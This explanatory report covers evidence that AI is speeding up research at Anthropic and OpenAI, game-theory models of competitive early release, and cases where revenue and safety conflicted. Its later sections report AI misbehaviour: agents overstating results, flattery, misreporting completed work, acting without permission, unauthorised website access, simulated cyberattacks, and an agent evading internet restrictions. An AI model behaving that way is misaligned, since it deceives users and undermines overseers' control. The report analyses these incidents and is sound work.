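Completed tasks are an input to research, and faster research should produce better models sooner. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt to find out whether it has. From August 12 to October 29, METR worked with company data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 people.

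The main public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster comes from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. After October 2025, the models' scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

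METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered that number very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Applying the same 80% to METR's low and high figures gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.1.

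The estimate covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic may also have advanced unusually slowly in the period METR used for comparison, which would make the recent pace look faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Ruling out training compute as the cause doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because a developer can also spend more on experiments and staff.

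Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects, estimating in informal polls in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them little thought. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already criticised an earlier survey, asking what the exact question was and how long people had spent on it. Another reason for caution is that programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Even if the estimate of 12 is accurate, it does not mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast. In the table above, 12 times the effort with the same compute speeds up progress only 2.5 times, which is within METR's range.

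Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that each researcher's output had at least doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with these assumptions. AI often writes longer code than a person would, so the estimate could easily be too high.

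OpenAI's models show a smaller speed-up on a similar index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two periods overlap. Over a few months of 2026, the agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold. Either most of that extra work did little to speed up progress, or its results had not yet reached finished models.

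### The fall in pre-training loss

OpenAI has since published a measure that shows a far sharper change. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4's 0.91 to 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

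In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. METR would have expected a slowdown, because under standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute and data, each further reduction should be harder to achieve.

That does not mean OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. From 2023 to late 2025, the company made most of its progress in post-training and in models that reason step by step, which this measure does not capture. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so the recent pace looks especially fast compared with a period when pre-training hardly improved. He also reports concerns that a change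 in how OpenAI divides text into tokens or the small amount of test data may have distorted the curve.

In a footnote, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration in pre-training mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, though it also credits AI with meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. The loss figures are good evidence that pre-training has sped up, but they don't show that using models in-house caused it.

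### Research that agents could not do

Agents did much worse when researchers asked them to produce something new on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

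In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a failure rate, and the models were older than those METR saw at Anthropic. Even so, the outcome resembles the case of code that passed its tests but did not satisfy the project's maintainers.

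These failures don't rule out a real speed-up. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting people and makes few contributions entirely on its own. An agent that does the engineering can save days if a person chooses the question and notices when a result is wrong. Without that person, an agent that exaggerates its success is much less useful. Such exaggeration is also a reason to be wary of research figures that rely on AI ratings. A developer deciding how many chips to reserve for in-house use should therefore count the skilled researchers it has to direct the agents.

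### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended share filing on November 10, 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

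METR's figures may explain why Anthropic made that distinction. Its central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, but the part due to AI works out to a factor of about 1.7. If only that part counts, current models fall slightly short of the line, and a modest improvement would cross it. Based on her colleagues' report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. She and Anthropic may differ over whether to count the whole speed-up or only the part AI caused.

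A threshold that includes expected progress has the practical advantage of taking effect earlier. METR notes that improvements in models are a lagging measure, because they appear only once the research has produced a finished model. By then the developer may have been using the model in-house for months. If Anthropic had waited for clear proof that AI had doubled its pace, it could have passed the threshold well before saying so.

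In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR later concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

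### Judging progress from outside

People outside the developers usually judge progress by testing the models on sale, so they would already have missed part of the change at Anthropic. Zvi observes that, from released models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

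A delay before release also hides more improvement from outsiders when progress is faster. If a developer holds back each model for four months and the pace of progress doubles, outsiders are behind by what used to be eight months of improvement. A one-year delay would leave them two years behind, measured at the old pace.

Revenue could mislead forecasters even more. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) uses leading developers' revenue as an outside gauge of progress. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But a developer that moved chips from serving customers to research would sell less while its models improved faster. Such a move could explain the third-quarter fall in Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, although its expensive short-term contracts would also have lowered that figure.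 Forecasters therefore need to know how a developer used its chips as well as how much it earned.

Developers could publish measures of progress without releasing the models. Microsoft followed OpenAI in reporting a test loss, giving 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures could be compared because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies tokenize text the same way. Other developers would need a common set of test data and a measure that doesn't depend on how text is tokenized.

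Disclosure has drawbacks for the developer, and perhaps for everyone else. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what had caused the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a better reason to withhold methods than to withhold a single measure of progress, especially now that OpenAI has published one. Zvi suggests that securities law may also be deterring Anthropic from disclosing more. The company is in a quiet period until December 14 after its share sale, and investors could ask why any figure it released now had been missing from the prospectus.

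## Modelling when competing firms release too early

A developer that has decided to sell a new model must also choose when to release it. More testing might reveal a dangerous fault, but a rival could release first and take the customers. Economists study such choices as games, in which each firm's best decision depends on what the others do. These games leave out most of what happens inside a company, but they can show when competition leads firms to release too early and which remedies would help.

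### Two firms and one accident

Suppose two firms each have a model that is ready to sell but not fully tested. If one releases early and the other waits, the early firm earns $100 million and the other earns $40 million. If both release early or both wait, each earns $70 million. A later release is safe, but each early release has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs both firms $50 million apiece, perhaps because customers lose trust in AI products generally.

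If both release early, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Assuming a second accident would add nothing to the cost, each firm expects to earn 70 − 0.19 × 50, or $60.5 million. The table shows what one firm expects to earn in each case, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 70 | 35 |
| Firm releases early | 95 | 60.5 |

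Releasing early pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms do it and earn $60.5 million each instead of the $70 million they would each earn if both waited. A promise to wait would not help much, because either firm could gain $25 million by breaking it.

The firms also ignore losses to outsiders. If an accident costs outsiders $1 billion, two early releases cause them an expected loss of $190 million, more than the $121 million the firms earn together. Outsiders may also gain from having the products sooner, but the firms ignore those gains too.

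Now let the accident cost each firm D million dollars. If the rival waits, a firm prefers to wait when 70 > 100 − 0.1D, so D must be above 300. If the rival releases early, a firm prefers to do the same when 70 − 0.19D > 40 − 0.1D, so D must be below about 333. Between these values, both firms waiting and both releasing early are stable outcomes, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its decision alone.

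If an accident costs $320 million, for example, two firms that both wait earn $70 million each, and a firm that released early while the other waited would expect $68 million. But if both release early, each expects only $9.2 million, and a firm that waited while the other released early would expect $8 million. Both could therefore be stuck releasing early, for less than a seventh of what they would earn by waiting. A credible promise to wait from one firm is enough to prevent this, because the other then prefers to wait too. If an accident costs $50 million, the firms need a rule that someone enforces.

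Liability that falls only on the firm responsible could also make firms wait. With the original shared cost of $50 million, an extra penalty of more than $255 million for causing an accident makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms would also wait without the penalty if they shared the market more evenly, with the leader earning $74 million and the follower $66 million. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches similar conclusions about a race between the United States and China. In that model, shared catastrophic risk doesn't deter early deployment, but private liability and a shared prize weaken the incentive to deploy early.

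### What rivals know about each other

Firms can also cut corners on safety to varying degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early paper on AI races, models n teams that each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

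Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en),

with s capped at 1. More teams make each team less careful, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with many rivals it seldom does.

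The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Risk falls when teams mind less who wins (lower e) and when capability matters more relative to cutting corners (higher μ). Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

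Knowing rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous in this model because a leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits.

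The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, meaning that a leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, much as early release and waiting are in the two-firm game when an accident costs between $300 million and $333 million. Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain stable even when that research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

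Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two models reach different conclusions about information because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond when a rival speeds up. AI developers train one model after another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits them better. This gives developers a reason to disclose what their unreleased models can do, provided that rivals can't also learn from the disclosure how to go faster.

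### The number of firms and the size of the prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build advanced AI, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe if it succeeds. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

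When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect a loss even if they win. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, including those that stayed out of the race. Suppose advanced AI has a 50% chance of earning the winner $100 billion and a 50% chance of costing every firm $150 billion. On average, the winner would lose $25 billion. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out would lose $75 billion on average, so it does better to race and win.

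The same number of firms marks the point at which extra resources change from helpful to harmful. More money per firm always brings advanced AI sooner. With few firms, it can also make the AI safer, because they can afford more safety work alongside their other research, but with many firms it makes the AI more dangerous. Early revenue could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms receive it. UChicago Harris also suggests that developers may ask for regulation partly because a common rule would relieve them of the pressure to keep up with each other.

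Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the pressure comes from the prize. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A month's delay gives safety research more time, but it also costs a developer some of its chance of winning. A developer accepts the delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least

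Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start, and π the prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn. The Nr term appears because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three together, nobody would lose ground, and they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

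| Case | Share of compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing, head start worth half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

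These results are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and then chose κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore can't show that the prize drives real developers. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the prize explained an average of 44% of the gap between racing and a common rule, down from 65%.

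One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the agreed pace, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% under a common rule. The Chicago researchers are more hopeful that rivals would follow a firm that committed to slowing down. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than three times what each would keep without winning it, and by speeding up if it is less.

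Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model, if the accord led every developer to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of compute, they would respond by racing harder. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

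### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Competition can also make firms wait longer than is best for them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two firms that can each release a product in either of two periods. An early release reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If it is, the firm keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives. A firm that waits can test its product privately, but the test may miss a danger.

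Suppose a safe product earns $100 million per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million, and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. An early release then loses an average of $10 million in the first period. If testing is perfect, the firms learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn by waiting, so their combined profit is highest if they wait.

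Each firm also considers the value of a head start, which is the chance that both products are safe multiplied by the extra market share that the leader keeps. If the rival waits, releasing early pays only if the head start is worth more than $10 million. If the rival also releases early, the threshold falls to $5 million because the two firms split the first-period loss. Between these thresholds, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to do so, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out.

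| Leader's later market share | Flaws in the two products | Value of a head start | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Identical | $13.5 million | Both release early |
| 80% | Unrelated | $6.1 million | Both early or both wait |
| 70% | Identical | $9 million | Both early or both wait |
| 70% | Unrelated | $4.1 million | Both wait |

Shared flaws make a race more likely because, if one firm's product is safe, the other's is too. A firm with a safe product can therefore expect to face a competitor, which is when a head start is most useful.

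The opposite problem arises when products have the same flaws and tests are poor, because a firm can let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. Suppose the chance of danger is 62%, the test catches 72% of dangerous products, and the leader keeps 60% of the market. On average, each firm earns $7 million if both release early and $4.1 million if both wait. If only one releases early, it loses $1.2 million and the other earns $15.2 million. Each firm therefore earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn less than if both had released early.

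The waiting is excessive only from the firms' point of view. When an accident would do enormous harm to other people and the two periods count equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm releases early.

Choi and colleagues also calculate how much liability would align the firms' joint interest with society's. If an accident does total harm H and consumers gain C dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay H / (1 + C). If H is $1 billion and C is 4, the firm should pay $200 million. It pays less than the full harm because it receives only part of the benefit. But this rule corrects only what the firms would choose together, and either could still release early to get ahead of the other. They therefore suggest regulating risky releases directly or reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open models.

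### When competition makes products safer

Competition can increase spending on safety when accidents hurt the paying customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking loses the agency money or damages its reputation. Both the agency and the developer can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

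An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, so competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. With five agencies selling close substitutes (γ = 0.8 in the model), and accidents that halve when safety data doubles, each agency aims for about 1.9 times as much data as would maximise combined profit. Competition for customers therefore encourages care in this model, although it encourages early release in the others.

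The developer may still spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it bargains over the price with each one separately and collects only part of the benefit. It collects less when it charges by the token than when it charges a flat fee. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from pay-per-use, so the weaker incentive under per-token pricing is probably the more relevant one.

A larger market makes safety training more worthwhile, because each improvement prevents accidents across more sales. But if accidents halve when safety data doubles, doubling the market raises the agencies' target for safety data by only about 41%. Safety spending therefore grows more slowly than sales. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it is a better guide to bad advice from a chatbot than to an AI system that helps someone build a weapon.

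### What a larger early market changes

A larger market for early useful capabilities increases the gain from releasing first. With a 10% accident risk, waiting is stable only if an accident costs each firm more than ten times what it gains by moving first. In the original example, the cost was less than twice the gain. If every payoff in the two-firm game doubles, the gain from moving first rises from $30 million to $60 million, and waiting is stable only if an accident costs each firm more than $600 million. But if most of the cost of an accident is lost sales, that cost doubles too, and the firms' decision stays the same.

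The effect of extra revenue also depends on who gets it. In Gan's example with three developers, each accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least about 8.3%. Doubling the winner's prize raises that threshold to about 10.8%, while doubling what each developer keeps regardless of who wins lowers it to about 5.8%. Steady income from coding tools should therefore make developers more cautious if they expect to keep it even if they are not first, and less cautious if they think the leader will take it all.

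High revenue may attract new firms. In the two-firm game, a firm whose rival has already released early adds 9 percentage points to the chance of an accident by doing the same. With four such rivals it adds only 6.6 points, since one of them may cause the accident anyway. If moving early is worth an extra $30 million, early release by all firms remains stable until an accident costs each firm about $457 million with five firms, compared with $333 million with two. A penalty on the firm responsible works better in a crowded market, because a firm that waits avoids it whatever the others do. With five firms and the original shared cost of $50 million, a penalty of about $267 million would be enough to deter early release.

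But a growing market does not necessarily attract more competitors. Choi and colleagues point out that the cost of training leading models is also rising quickly, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Forecasters should therefore compare revenue with the cost of competing before assuming that more revenue will bring more competitors.

A bigger market also increases the harm an accident can do. When banks, hospitals and power companies rely on the same few models, one flaw can disrupt them all. This risk makes a developer more careful to the extent that it would lose customers or pay damages after an accident. If most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer, market growth increases the danger more than it increases the developer's incentive to be careful.

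### Why known danger may not stop a release

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people might release a model even if they knew it could cause human extinction. The person deciding bears only a small part of the harm, and the danger may be uncertain or decades away, while the benefit is immediate.

One of Grace's examples is a person choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that hiring such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about that. But one more customer makes very little difference, and hiring the human lawyer would cost $9,900 more.

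As another example, suppose someone can cancel the release of the largest model yet, which they think has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. If they value humanity's future as much as ten of their own careers, avoiding that risk is worth a tenth of a career to them, so they will release the model if cancelling would damage their career by more than that. If they also think there is an 80% chance that someone else would release a similar model anyway, cancelling reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, which is worth a fiftieth of a career.

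The argument is weaker when the danger is near and would harm the person deciding. In the two-firm game, firms wait if releasing early would hurt them enough. But learning that a model is dangerous doesn't give a firm that reason to wait unless it expects to suffer the harm or pay for it. Better evidence of danger would therefore do more to delay releases if it also led to legal liability, lost customers or a rule that bound competitors.

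### Which assumptions fit the present market

These results all come from assumptions rather than records of actual release decisions, so their value depends on how well the assumptions fit the real market. A single race with one winner describes today's market poorly, because rivals usually match a new model within months. An ordinary release therefore probably gives a small and temporary advantage, which fits Choi and colleagues' model when the leader's share is only a little above half.

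In a race to advanced AI, however, a leader that uses its best model in-house might extend its lead instead of losing it. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by the Chicago researchers fit that situation better, though nobody knows how large the prize would be or how long it would last.

The assumption that products have similar flaws looks realistic, because developers use similar methods and sometimes train models on each other's outputs. Developers would therefore learn something about their own models from a competitor's accident. It's less clear that an accident would cost all of them money, which is an assumption of the two-firm game. New regulation could hurt the whole industry, but customers might instead move to a competitor, and the risk of losing them would give each developer more reason to be careful.

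A developer can undo a release by switching off a model that runs on its own computers, as in Choi and colleagues' account, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Most of the models also leave out firms' internal use of AI systems before release. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm causes no harm while it waits, and in Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden capabilities, neither profit nor danger begins until deployment. Real developers benefit from using unreleased systems for research, and those systems could also cause harm inside the company. Delaying a release could therefore leave much of the danger in place while giving outsiders less chance to notice it.

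The firms also differ, since OpenAI relies on investors much more heavily than Anthropic does. In the two-firm game with an accident cost of $320 million, both firms could agree to wait. But if one of them needs sales so badly that moving early is worth an extra $60 million to it instead of $30 million, it will release early whatever its rival does. The rival then does slightly better by releasing early too, even though moving early is still worth only an extra $30 million to it.

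## What developers did when revenue and safety conflicted

Game-theoretic models specify every firm's payoffs, but outsiders judging a real release decision have to guess them. A developer that delays a model may be worried about safety, short of chips or unhappy with the product. If a released model misbehaves, its developer may have ignored a warning or never received one.

### How to judge a case

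Each case should be judged by what the developer knew, what it stood to lose from a delay, what it did, and whether another motive would explain the decision equally well. If nobody had noticed a model's fault before release, the developer made a mistake but didn't put revenue ahead of safety. Nor does a developer sacrifice revenue by holding back a model that nobody would have bought.

Suppose a developer that puts safety first would hold back a faulty model 90% of the time, and one that cares only about profit would do so 30% of the time. Holding the model back is then 3 to 1 evidence that the developer puts safety first. But if the fault would also drive customers away, the profit-seeking developer might hold the model back 80% of the time, and the ratio drops to 9 to 8. So the most informative cases are those where the model would have sold well but harmed people who weren't customers.

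### Microsoft and Google in early 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In long conversations it insulted and threatened users, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

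Microsoft had some warning. In November 2022, people testing the chatbot in India had complained on a Microsoft support forum about hostile answers. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft not to rush. Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model and that it had not fully expected people to use a search tool for entertainment.

A short delay would have cost Microsoft little. The company told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year. If the chatbot had gained Microsoft one point, a month's delay would have cost about $167 million, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. But Microsoft also saw a rare chance to embarrass Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance."

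Google had more to lose, because search advertising brought in more than $160 billion in 2022. It had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had kept it from the public, partly because wrong answers could damage its reputation. After ChatGPT became popular, Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's launch. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023.

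That April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that one had asked the company not to launch it. According to the report, the head of the team that reviewed AI products for ethical problems had overruled a finding that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch.

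Google more clearly rushed. Its staff had identified the fault, and the company had held back a similar system until a rival threatened its main business. The danger was modest, though, and Google told users that Bard was an experiment. Neither company was short of money. A developer can therefore hurry because a rival's product threatens its existing revenue.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

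In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost everything users told it, including bad business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of what it knew before the release. The update did well on standard tests, and users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, and later said this was the wrong decision. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check.

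Delaying the update another week would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, because people were already paying for the product it changed. So it is hard to argue that the company knowingly gave up safety for a large reward. Commercial pressure probably mattered earlier, when OpenAI chose what to measure. A developer that picks the version users like best will sometimes pick one that flatters them, even if nobody wants a less safe product. OpenAI later said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

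### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June. Dario Amodei gave these dates in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, and said the company had waited until it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, Anthropic let selected partners use a version called Mythos Preview to find security flaws in their own software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

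In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without similar safeguards. The limited release therefore gave defenders a head start of a few months.

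Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by delaying the general release of Mythos. If that release would have raised revenue by 10% in the second quarter of 2026, the delay cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in sales, or roughly $0.8 billion after the costs of serving customers and selling to them. But the loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic was short of chips that spring and would have had to move some to Mythos from models that were already selling.

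A shortage of chips could also explain why Anthropic released Mythos to only a few customers. It explains less well why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain critical software, which were not necessarily the highest bidders. Anthropic also had other reasons to accept a limited release, because it could use the model for its own research and keep competitors from training on its outputs. Even so, Mythos is the best evidence of restraint among these cases. Its hacking ability threatened mainly people who weren't Anthropic's customers, so a company that cared only about sales would have had much less reason to wait.

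### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was less honest than its predecessor when telling users what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

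OpenAI clearly knew about these faults. The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before the company's annual conference for software developers, where OpenAI has often launched new products. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those customers. Its revenue shortfall of about $1 billion a month in late November is a generous upper limit on what the decision cost, because by then the company was selling a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

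The faults were also bad for business, because a company that uses an agent to change its software doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. OpenAI also had its reputation to consider. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company apologised the same day for its poor response after its models accessed Australian government websites without permission. A developer that cared only about profit might well have cancelled the release, so this decision is weaker evidence than Mythos of what a developer would give up for the sake of outsiders.

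OpenAI also judged GPT-6.1 Astra against GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two older OpenAI models. The institute published these results after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

Cancelling a release doesn't stop a developer from using the model in-house. Mint points out that many of the known security incidents involved internal models OpenAI had never planned to sell. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be safe internally as well, but described the standard for releasing them to users as "extremely high". OpenAI's most relevant decision about internal risk came a week earlier, when it paused training on its most capable models because an agent had got around the company's internet restrictions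 and queried a public chatbot.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

A developer can try to settle conflicts between revenue and safety before it knows how much a model will earn. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause development if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The company was then worth about $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

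*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the original policy allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. The second version, in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. In response, SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

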